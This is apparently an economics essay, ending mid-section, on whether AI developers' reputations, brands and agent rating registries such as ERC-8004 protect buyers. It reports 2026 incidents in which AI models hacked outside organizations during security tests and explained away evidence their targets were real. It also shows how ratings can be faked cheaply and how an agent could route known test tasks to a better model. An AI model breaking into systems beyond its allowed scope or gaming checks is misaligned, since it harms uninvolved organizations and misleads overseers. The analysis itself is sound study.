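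The organizations that the agents entered were outsiders that had agreed to nothing. Judging by the evidence on fines and pollution, a firm loses little business when it harms such victims. The chance of discovery also varied widely. Hundreds of agents attacking one platform attracted attention within days, while at least two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered did not know until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had not looked, those cases might never have become known.

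A buyer could hardly have foreseen any of this from the developers' reputations. Anthropic is known largely for safety, yet its models were involved. By the end of May, models from both Anthropic and Google had entered outside systems, but neither company found out until July. Fear of exposure can't deter a developer from a lapse it doesn't know about, except that it might have led the developer to check its tests more carefully.

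The testing firm Irregular was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so its involvement was a better clue to the risk than the developer's name. A buyer who spread its business among the three to reduce risk would still have been relying on the same contractor. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have confirmed that the test machines were offline before starting.

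A developer's reputation may still be useful evidence. Large developers run a great many tests, and the public record doesn't allow a fair comparison of their accident rates with those of smaller firms. The incidents are also weak evidence about products on sale. When Anthropic ran the cybersecurity filters from its released products on the three main cases, the filters would have blocked all of them. The retailer's returns agent may be unlikely to hack anybody, even if it runs on one of these models. But a retailer that took a developer's name as evidence of careful testing had weaker evidence than it thought.

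### Why a developer might keep quiet

Suppose Alder's builder finds a serious lapse in its own records. Publishing it would cost the builder 5% of its future profit, or $9.5 million, while having a journalist uncover it later would cost 20%, or $38 million. Keeping quiet is cheaper on average if the chance of a leak is below 25%. A builder that reasons this way may also prefer not to search its records, since it would then have no findings to leak.

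Investors may give firms more reason to hide a poor environmental record. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that firms gain from environmental disclosure mainly when they already look good, and that investors may penalize firms that reveal a poor record.

Google's case shows that a company can look safer by not disclosing its incidents. Google learned of the May break-ins at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). In the following weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents on the public record. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a lapse. A buyer who chose a developer by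 counting incidents in August would have ranked Google ahead of Anthropic only because Anthropic had published its incidents and Google hadn't. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping quiet "for months", although by The Irish Times' account it had known for about seven weeks.

Customers could defeat this tactic by treating silence as a bad sign if they knew that every developer had searched its records. Developers with little to hide would then publish their results to set themselves apart, and only the worst would stay silent. But customers can't easily tell a developer that searched and found nothing from one that never looked. Asking how much a developer searched, as well as what it found, would help. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which is more informative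 than a clean record from a developer that has never described a search. But Anthropic did the search itself, partly with its own model, so customers still have to take its word for the result.

A developer that publishes its incidents can still present them in a favourable light. In July, Anthropic listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and judged its own to be closer to operational failures than to model failures. It withdrew that judgment in September. It had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and explained away good evidence that their targets were real. It also admitted that its checks before release had not revealed the potential for such severe misbehaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but a customer who read only the July report would have thought too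 well of its models.

The same problem affects outside investigators, who need developers to give them access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues found that it removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from what they flag in the text.

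### How customers and developers reacted

If reputation works as Klein and Leffler described, some customers should have left. Business customers did pay attention. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a guide for companies that run AI agents, which hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed. But a security chief can study the guide and still renew the contract. Better evidence would be more cancelled contracts, lower usage or larger discounts to keep customers than there would have been anyway. Company valuations are a poor substitute because many other things affect them. Meta and Google also earn most of their money from advertising, so even a clean event study of their shares would reveal little about the customers who use their agents.

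Customers who wanted to leave had few alternatives. Almost all the products in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all three developers had incidents. A customer who left OpenAI in July for a developer with a clean record might have chosen Google. The threat of leaving is weak when every large supplier has the same fault. A developer that expects its rivals to have accidents too also has less reason to prevent its own.

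The developers' response is the best evidence that reputation matters. OpenAI locked down the research model behind most of the attack, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and imposed controls that it acknowledged would slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and has since set conditions that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Both companies gave up time against competitors, even though neither was directly protecting its customers' data.

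Both companies also gave outside investigators access. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI gave them over a thousand of the agents' transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. Fortune (2026) reported in July that other AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI. If developers now compete to give investigators more access, reputation is doing some good.

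There are other explanations. The agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network, so OpenAI had reason to tighten security even if no customer heard of the attack. Lawsuits and regulatory investigations followed the incidents, and the companies may have worried more about these than about their customers. The responses also varied. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), but its first statement was so short and vague that Huo (2026) could report little from it in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

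The timing suggests that reputation did more to shape the response than to prevent the accidents. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and an outage in July, and resumed its cybersecurity tests after repairs. The delays and outside investigators came only after Hugging Face had gone public. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's announcement, when it could easily imagine being exposed next. This order of events also fits a simpler explanation, that neither company understood the danger until it saw the damage. Either way, one company's exposure led another to look for its own lapses, so one discovery can make others more likely.

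To make such discoveries routine, METR has asked AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigating or at least review it. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. Better records could help even if they caught only a small share of lapses. For example, Alder's builder would find the $5 million safety measure worth buying once the probability of discovery rose from 1% to about 2.6%, provided its customers had a safer alternative.

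## Whether a firm's name says anything about its next model

Even if a developer opened all its records, the retailer would learn only about models the developer has already made, and the retailer will mostly be running later ones. Alder's builder may switch to a new model within months of the sale, and neither the builder nor the retailer will have any experience with that model at the time.

### One name over several products

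When a firm sells several products under one name, economists call it umbrella branding or brand stretching. It can reassure buyers, because a bad product hurts sales of the others. In *Stretching firm and brand reputation* (2000), Cabral cites two examples from earlier research. When American regulators recalled a dangerous drug, the maker's shares fell by more than the lost profit on that drug could explain. And when the Audi 5000 became notorious for sudden acceleration in 1986, demand for the Audi Quattro fell too.

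In Cabral's model, a firm has a record with one product and is about to launch a second of the same quality. The firm knows this quality, but buyers don't. It can sell the second product under the old name or a new one. Later it will sell the first product again, and buyers will pay less for it if the second has done badly under the same name. A good firm risks less by reusing its name, since its new product will probably do well. The better of two firms with equally good records is therefore more willing to reuse its name, so buyers can treat that choice as a good sign in itself.

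A firm's true quality affects whether it puts its name on a new product only through later sales of the first product. If the new product will bring in most of the profit, the firm has little reason to protect the old one, and Cabral finds that firms then exploit a good reputation to sell the new product. AI developers are in a similar position, because each new model soon replaces the last. They still have future models to protect, but they put the company's name on nearly everything they release, so a buyer learns little from seeing it on one more model.

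That leaves the assumption that both products have the same quality. Suppose buyers are 90% sure that a developer's current model is safe, and would give a model from an unknown developer an even chance. With probability *k*, the new model takes after the old one and is safe only if the old one was. Otherwise it has an even chance, like a stranger's. The new model is then safe with probability

k × 90% + (1 − k) × 50%

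If it turns out to be unsafe, Bayes' rule shows how far buyers should lower their opinion of the old one:

| *k* | Chance that the new model is safe | Chance that the old model is safe, once the new one proves unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |

If nothing carries over from a firm's old model to its new one, buyers can't learn anything about the new model from the firm's name, and a bad new model doesn't hurt the old one's reputation. Cabral's result depends on some carry-over. Cabral also conjectures that firms would be more willing to use an existing name for a new model when less carries over, and buyers therefore have less reason to trust the name.

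Other economic models need weaker assumptions. According to Cabral, Wernerfelt (1988) did not need to assume that quality carries over between products, because in that model using the old name costs more than creating a new one, and only a firm with good products finds it worthwhile. Thal (2007), in *On the Signaling and Feedback Effects of Umbrella Branding*, found that a shared name can signal to buyers that two products are alike in quality even if they have no technology in common. But Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, found that a firm may still sometimes choose to sell bad products under a shared name. An AI developer pays little or nothing extra to put its usual name on a model, so the retailer can't rely much on Wernerfelt's argument and has to ask what carries over from the developer's earlier models.

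### What passes from one model to the next

A developer's good record is reasonable evidence that it will take care with its next model, because its staff and routines mostly carry over from one model to the next. The people who tested the last model will probably test the next one, using many of the same tests. A developer that investigated its last accident thoroughly has people who know how to investigate another.

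A firm's name is weaker evidence about how its new model will behave. A carmaker can fit last year's brakes to this year's car, but an AI developer has to train good behaviour into each new model and check that the training worked. Even a little extra training can have wide effects. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a chosen set of examples) in one subject also changes its answers in others.

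A firm's good record is least informative about abilities its earlier models lacked. Tests showing that the last model couldn't break into a company network offer no reassurance about a successor that can. Procedures that were good enough for earlier models may also be inadequate for more capable ones. The unsealed tests that led to the break-ins of 2026 would probably have done no harm if the models had been too weak to attack a real company, and perhaps nobody would have noticed the mistake.

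A product can also get worse without a new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, received altered instructions. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer who checked only the model's name would have missed all these problems. They were also lapses in the developers' own procedures, which are supposed to carry over best from one model to the next.

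Therefore, *k* is probably well above zero for a developer's diligence and much lower for a model's behaviour, but any specific number would be a guess. The retailer can ask which tests the developer repeated on the new model and which it added because the new model can do more.

### Builders who borrow a developer's name

Most agents run on one of three model families, so Birch's sales page can truthfully advertise a famous model. But the model developer's reputation isn't a reason to trust the tools, permissions and instructions that Birch's builder added.

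The builder may also have much less to lose than the developer. Suppose Birch's builder can save $3 million by leaving out a safeguard, with an even chance that a scandal follows. The scandal would cost the builder $2 million in future business. It would cost the developer and its other builders $50 million, because many customers would blame the model. The expected loss is $26 million, but the builder bears only $1 million of that, less than it saves, so it leaves the safeguard out. Economists call this free-riding on a shared name.

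Restaurant chains have the same problem. A chain owns some of its outlets and franchises others to independent owners, who trade under its name but keep their own profits. Customers usually can't tell which is which. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, compared hygiene at the two kinds of outlet using 127,111 official inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, taking off, for example, three points for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. Customers rarely saw the results until January 1998, when inspectors began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

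| | Average score before grade cards | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chain outlets, company-owned | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chain outlets, franchised | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| All restaurants | 76.8 | 89.6 |

Before the cards, chain restaurants scored about 3.7 points higher than similar independents in the same city, and franchised outlets scored 0.6 to 0.7 points below company-owned ones. Chains might find it cheaper to keep clean, so Jin and Leslie looked at what happened once customers could see each restaurant's own grade. Independents improved by 3.9 points more than chains, and franchised outlets by 1.1 points more than company-owned ones. Two outlets of the same chain should face much the same cleaning costs, so franchisees probably improved more because they had been relying on the chain's name.

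At Burger King, franchised outlets scored 4.89 points lower than company-owned ones before the cards and about the same afterwards. But McDonald's and Taco Bell had no such gap before the cards, and in one version of the analysis the overall gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Twenty outlets that passed from a chain to a franchisee before the cards came in scored higher after the transfer, perhaps because new owners tend to make improvements. There is fairly strong evidence that a chain's name kept its restaurants cleaner, but weaker evidence of free-riding, whose effect looks small next to the benefit of belonging to a chain.

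The effect could be larger among agent builders. Restaurant chains send inspectors to their franchisees, and Jin and Leslie found better hygiene in chains with more of their outlets in Los Angeles, where the head office could presumably monitor them more closely. But a developer that sells access to its model over the internet is unlikely to know what refund limit each builder has set. However, a builder usually has its own name to protect, and the retailer can see that name, whereas a diner can't see who owns a Burger King. The retailer should give Birch's builder little credit for its choice of model and judge the builder by what it added to the model.

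### The same name with a different model behind it

Sometimes the retailer is even wrong about which model it is using. Many models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and builders often rent these from hosting companies. A host can save money by running a compressed version, or by sending some requests to a smaller model, while charging for the one it advertises. If the advertised model badly mishandles one case in 10,000 and the substitute one in 1,000, sending just a tenth of cases to the substitute nearly doubles serious failures, from 10 to 19 per 100,000 cases.

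Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to catch this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed models score almost the same as the originals. Researchers have built more sensitive tests. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely first words. They flagged an endpoint when those probabilities shifted sharply.

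The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were on open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or chips. When asked about the changes, two providers said they couldn't share details, and two others never replied.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detected changes to models using only the text of their replies. They used prompts for which two first words were almost equally likely, because even a slight change to the model would then make one of them dominate. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was certainly a replacement, in which the hosting company Together AI had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Together AI had announced the switch in its public changelog, but a builder who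 didn't read it could have kept using the old name without realizing the model had changed.

The same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the developer Moonshot, in November 2025. The answers from one host, DeepInfra, shifted at nearly every check, while those from Moonshot's own endpoint stayed stable throughout. Some shifts have innocent causes; another host, Parasail, confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. But Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety tests may no longer apply after an unannounced change, whatever its cause.

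The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, put a fixed set of questions to 24 endpoints at three resellers and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely. In tests on endpoints whose true model was known, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of correctly labelled endpoints, so chance errors are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24.

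At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the advertised family, which would have saved the reseller little money. A match did not guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The resold version also gave less harmful answers to one kind of attack than the official version did, so a deployer that tested safety through a reseller would have overestimated the official model's safety.

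These findings are about resellers, so they aren't evidence about developers' own services. The resellers have little reputation to lose. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote up its results. Klein and Leffler would have expected sellers like these to behave worse than OpenAI, but the two audits used different methods, so their results can't be compared directly.

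A provider that replaces the model only occasionally is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test in which the auditor runs the advertised model and counts the provider's replies that this model would have been very unlikely to give. The researchers created mixtures in which a substitute answered one request in ten. Using 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two earlier methods, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught none in the set-ups where the researchers compared them.

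But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* didn't detect any substitutions either in one set-up, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use the test on closed models such as Claude. Because the researchers created the mixtures themselves, the results don't show how often providers mix in a substitute.

Alder's builder reruns its hostile-message tests whenever the underlying model changes, but this protects the retailer only if the builder finds out about the change. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with their text-only method would cost about 52 cents a year for each endpoint they followed. The builder could rerun its tests whenever a check indicated a change. It still wouldn't know whether the provider had been serving the right model to begin with, because proof of that would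 have to come from the provider's own machines.

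## Public ratings of individual agents

The retailer could also judge each agent by how it has performed for other customers, rather than by its firm's name. If Alder and Birch each had a public record of past jobs, as eBay sellers do, the retailer would learn something about the agents themselves, including whatever Birch's builder added to its borrowed model. An unknown builder with a carefully made product could then compete with a famous one.

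### What a rating system needs

Bad ratings are no threat to a builder who can relaunch the agent under a new name for free. Friedman and Resnick (2001) concluded in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that where new names are free, people have to treat newcomers with suspicion. For example, customers might pay 50 cents less per return for an agent's first 1,000 returns. Relaunching would then cost the builder $500, enough to deter a lapse that would save less than that. But every honest newcomer would lose $500 too.

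Even a permanent name doesn't protect customers from drift, since ratings from before a change of model describe a different product.

Reports also have to be honest and come from real customers. Otherwise a builder can praise its own agent through Sybil identities, which are multiple false identities controlled by one party. A receipt proves a job took place, but not that the review is truthful. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a competitor could give an agent real work and then report failures that never happened.

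Finally, scores have to be comparable. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose Birch and Alder both get 99% of order-status questions right, but Birch gets only 80% of disputed refunds right and Alder gets 90%. If 95% of Birch's jobs are order-status questions and Alder's jobs are an even mix, Birch's overall score is about 98% and Alder's is 94.5%. A retailer choosing an agent for refunds by overall score would pick Birch, even though Alder handles them better. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work.

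They also distinguish reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a private threshold each delegator sets for each task. The retailer might let an agent with a 95% record tag product photographs but require a much better record before letting it issue refunds. A good public score can also justify spending less on monitoring, but customers who have stopped checking an agent can't report errors they don't see, so the most trusted agents may end up with the least informative ratings.

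### An open registry of agents

The largest attempt so far to build such a system in the open is ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token linked to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner can change the file or sell the token, so a good record can end up attached to a different agent or owner.
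- The Reputation Registry holds ratings. Each is a number with optional labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to supporting evidence. Anyone can post one except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorized.
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as running a job again or proving which software did it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings, but no working Validation Registry on any of the blockchains, so they could study only identities and ratings.

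| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of faking a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

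Most of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had never linked to a file. A single stock description of a trading agent covered 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. The small shares with a declared service may overstate how many agents worked, because the researchers checked whether the file listed a service but not whether the service responded. When the data service ASPERN contacted 2,088 agent hosts on November 30, 2026, only 279 replied successfully.

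### How to fake a rating for a quarter of a cent

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the rules allow ratings of almost any size. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target *t*. It only has to equal

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

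Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one. Raising the average to *t* with ratings of 100 takes

n(t − m)/(100 − t)

of them, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that it takes less. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed just one perfect score to reach 90. The costs in the table are therefore the transaction fee for one rating.

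The averages would mean little even if nobody cheated. Some reviewers used the "review" label for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. On Base, 730 of the ratings above 100 were revenue figures.

Very few reviewers offered evidence that they had used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Customers might not bother to attach a receipt, so the researchers also looked for payments by reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% of them had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that agents there use for payment. The few ratings with a claimed receipt were no more reliable, because the registry doesn't check whether a receipt is real. On Base, 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

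To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged groups whose funding led back to the same account. Shared funding suggests Sybil identities but doesn't prove them, since a company might fund accounts for many independent customers. But the largest groups also behaved alike, working through long lists of agents with the same few scores and labels. The method can also miss campaigns, because it leaves out accounts funded through smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain). In one such case on Base, an operator funded 80 accounts that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and all but one then became inactive.

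Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the ratings flagged as fake raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Most agents couldn't be compared this way, because about 82% of rated agents across the three blockchains had no ratings left once the flagged ones were removed. The exact percentage depends on how accurate the flags are, but evidence would be scarce either way.

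The study is less informative about markets where more money is at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but still too little to be a business worth protecting. The true amounts may be higher, because many payments go through shared accounts. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone chose a worse agent or lost money because of a fake rating. The standard's designers expected outside services to filter the reviewers and calculate better scores than the raw average, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services for judging reviewers did not yet exist.

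### Whether the design has changed

Earlier drafts had two safeguards that the version launched in 2026 lacks. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent had to authorize a customer's feedback when it accepted a job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The later draft acknowledged that a builder could still invent customers and authorize them. But the authorization rule would have made it harder for strangers to wreck a rival's score, and the limit would have prevented anyone from doing so with one enormous negative number.

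There is little sign of a redesign since May. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal. They recommended fixed scales for each label, medians instead of averages, limits on each reviewer's influence, and checks that a payment really happened. In July, 0G Labs (2026), which runs its own blockchain, still described the standard as a draft and had deployed only the identity and reputation registries. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still called it a proposed standard and cited the study's findings as current risks. By about the start of December, according to ASPERN, ten accounts had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater, which is not much of a track record. These figures can't show whether the ratings have got better or worse since the study, because ASPERN covers a different set of blockchains.

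Several proposals try to add the missing parts. A separate Ethereum proposal would add a common risk score from 0 to 100, and developers in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* have proposed that agents put down deposits. *AgentValve* would limit how much trust can flow from honest agents to any group of accounts. If honest agents have extended $50 of trust to a group, a thousand new fake accounts inside the group still share that $50. But an honest newcomer nobody has vouched for also gets nothing, which is the same problem Friedman and Resnick described.

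Checking payments would offer limited protection because a builder can pay its own agent through a fake customer and lose only the fees. To deter this, the fees or deposits would have to rise with the value of a good score.

### Making false claims cost more than they earn

Mittal arrives at a similar condition from the lemons model. Today an agent advertises a skill by listing it, and a poor agent can list the same skill as a good one. Let *g* be the extra income an agent earns if customers think it is reliable, and *c* the total cost of keeping up that impression when it is false. Lying doesn't pay if

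c > g

An honest proof must also cost reliable agents less than *g* to be worthwhile for them. If a reputation for reliability is worth $10,000 and an honest proof costs $2,000, the system works as long as faking the proof costs more than $10,000.

Mittal proposes three ways to discourage false claims about what agents can do. First, each agent would publish a descriptor instead of a bare list of skills. The descriptor might state that the agent summarizes one type of contract clause correctly 91% of the time, on a named test of a given size and date, with lower accuracy on long documents. It would also name the model version and expire after 30 days. Second, customers could mix in test tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on signed test results from a third party. Third, the system would record the results of each agent's work, and would discard old evidence and require new tests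 whenever the agent's model changed.

The prospect of future sales gives sellers another reason not to lie. Mittal roughly estimates that a liar stands to lose δpg/(1 − δ), where *p* is the chance of being caught in each period. This has the same form as the earlier limit on when skimping is profitable. If *δ* is 0.95, the loss is 19*pg*, which exceeds *g* only if *p* is above about 5%. For a hidden safety fault with a 1% chance of discovery, the loss is only about a fifth of *g*, and tests or penalties would have to supply the rest of the deterrent. Mittal concedes that the lemons problem may have no solution of this kind where identities are disposable or nobody can check the work.

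Reliability matters more when agents hire other agents. In Mittal's example, one agent extracts the obligations from a contract, a second summarizes clauses for it, and a third resolves cross-references for the second. If each is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right only

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61%

of the time. If a check at each step caught and corrected half of the mistakes, this would rise to about 79%. But agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. Without the assumption of independence, individual scores of 85% tell a customer only that the chain is right somewhere between 55% and 85% of the time. Customers also see only the final answer, so they may give a bad rating to the agent they hired for a mistake made by one they have never heard of.

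The ERC-8004 evidence supports the first half of Mittal's argument. On Base, a fake rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent, far less than even the small sums at stake there, and the unchecked receipts didn't distinguish real reviews from fake ones, as the theory predicts. But the study didn't measure the quality of the agents, so it isn't evidence that careless agents drove out careful ones. Most registrations weren't agents at all, which is a different problem from bad agents crowding out good ones.

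No comparable evidence supports the remedy. Mittal's simulation recovers once *c* exceeds *g*, but it uses made-up reliabilities of 55% and 92% and assumes that customers can find out the right answer. The Validation Registry would have been the closest real test, but it wasn't running. The test tasks could also fail if an agent recognizes them and sends them to a better model.

### Why honest ratings miss rare harm

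Even if every reviewer were honest, ratings would mostly reflect how fast and successful an agent is. Suppose two agents, Alder and Birch, each handle 10,000 returns. Birch is a little quicker, so customers rate its ordinary cases 96 out of 100 on average, compared with 95 for Alder. Alder badly mishandles one case and Birch ten, and every affected customer notices and gives a zero. Alder's overall average is 94.99 and Birch's is 95.90, so Birch ranks higher despite having ten times as many serious failures.

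Counting serious incidents separately would fix the arithmetic, since the retailer would see one serious incident against ten. But customers can report only what they notice, so the count would miss most skipped identity checks and any security weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

Some failures come to light only long after the customer has left a rating, and Tomašev and colleagues would then update the agent's record. Rating systems commonly give older ratings less weight, which works against such updates. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents a platform that discounts ratings this way and asks reviewers for evidence, and it tests the platform's scoring against simulated liars and colluders. Discounting old ratings makes sense when the model behind an agent may have changed. But if ratings lost half their weight every month, a data leak from a year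 ago would count for less than a four-thousandth of its original weight, whether or not the builder had fixed the cause.

Outsiders are even harder to hear from. If the returns agent broke into a courier's computer system, the courier would have no receipt to attach to a complaint. Allowing only paying customers to leave ratings would block many fake reviews but would also exclude the courier. To account properly for safety, a rating system would need another way for outsiders to report harm, and someone to check their evidence.

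## Reputation and rules compared in market experiments

Brand names and public ratings protect buyers only if buyers notice when a seller has let them down. This protection is hard to measure in real markets because firms with good reputations differ from other firms in many ways. In a laboratory, researchers can run the same small market several times, let buyers recognize sellers in some versions but not in others, and count how often the sellers cheat. They can also replace reputation with a rule and compare the two.

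Most such experiments on credence goods use a model that Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer published in 2006.

### The market and its predictions

Suppose the retailer hires a firm to make its returns agent safe again after each change of model. Half the time the agent has a small problem, which either a quick fix or an overhaul will solve, and half the time it has a large one, which only an overhaul will solve. Only the firm can tell which problem the agent has. A quick fix costs the firm 2 and an overhaul costs it 6. A solved problem is worth 10 to the retailer and an unsolved one nothing. The retailer sees each firm's two prices and picks a firm, then has to pay for whatever the firm does. It can also stay out of the market, which is worth 1.6 to it.

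The firm can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment is a quick fix for a large problem. The retailer pays and the problem remains.
- Overtreatment is an overhaul for a small problem. It works, but wastes 4.
- Overcharging is a quick fix billed as an overhaul.

Four firms compete for four buyers, and prices are whole numbers. If every buyer gets the right treatment, each job creates 10 in value at an average cost of 4. That leaves a surplus of 6 per job, or 24 for the whole market. Prices only affect how buyers and firms split that surplus.

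With no rule, a firm that cares only about profit always does the quick fix and charges for an overhaul. Buyers expect this and look only at the overhaul price, *p*. They get 10 half the time and pay *p* every time, so their average gain is

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p

Buying beats staying out only if the price *p* is 3 or less. Competition brings the price down to 3, so the buyer earns 2 and the firm earns 1 on each job. Total earnings in the market are only 12, half of what they could be, because no firm solves the large problems.

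The first possible rule is observable treatment, which economists call "verifiability". The buyer can see which treatment the firm carried out, though not whether it was the right one, so the firm has to charge the matching price and can no longer overcharge. But it will still choose the treatment with the larger markup (price minus cost). At prices of 3 and 6, the markup is 1 on a quick fix and nothing on an overhaul, so the buyer should expect a quick fix every time and an average gain of 2. At prices of 3 and 7, both markups are 1. The firm gains nothing by cheating, and the model assumes it will then be honest. The buyer pays 5 on average and gains 5. Buyers should prefer the firm with the higher prices, so competition leads to prices of 3 and 7, and the market creates the full 24.

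The second rule, which economists call "liability", requires the firm to solve the problem, so it must do an overhaul when the problem is large. The firm will still bill every job as an overhaul, but the buyer is sure of a solution and only has to compare overhaul prices. Since jobs cost 4 on average, competition brings that price down to 5, and the buyer again gains 5. Overcharging moves money from buyer to firm without destroying any value, so the total is 24 here too.

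Some experiments repeat the market for 16 rounds and let each buyer recognize the firms it has dealt with, but not learn how they treated other buyers. In the basic theory, this private reputation changes nothing, because everyone knows which round is the last. Firms have no reason to be honest in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Dulleck and colleagues found one exception, which arises when several firms compete at the same price. A buyer then loses nothing by returning to the firm that treated it best, even in the final rounds, and the prospect of that extra business can keep some firms honest early on.

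### What people did

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this market for real money, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. They tested all 16 combinations of observable treatment, the duty, private reputation and competition. Sellers could also earn 1.6 by attracting no customers. These are the results with competition, where efficiency means the share of the possible gain over staying out that the market achieved:

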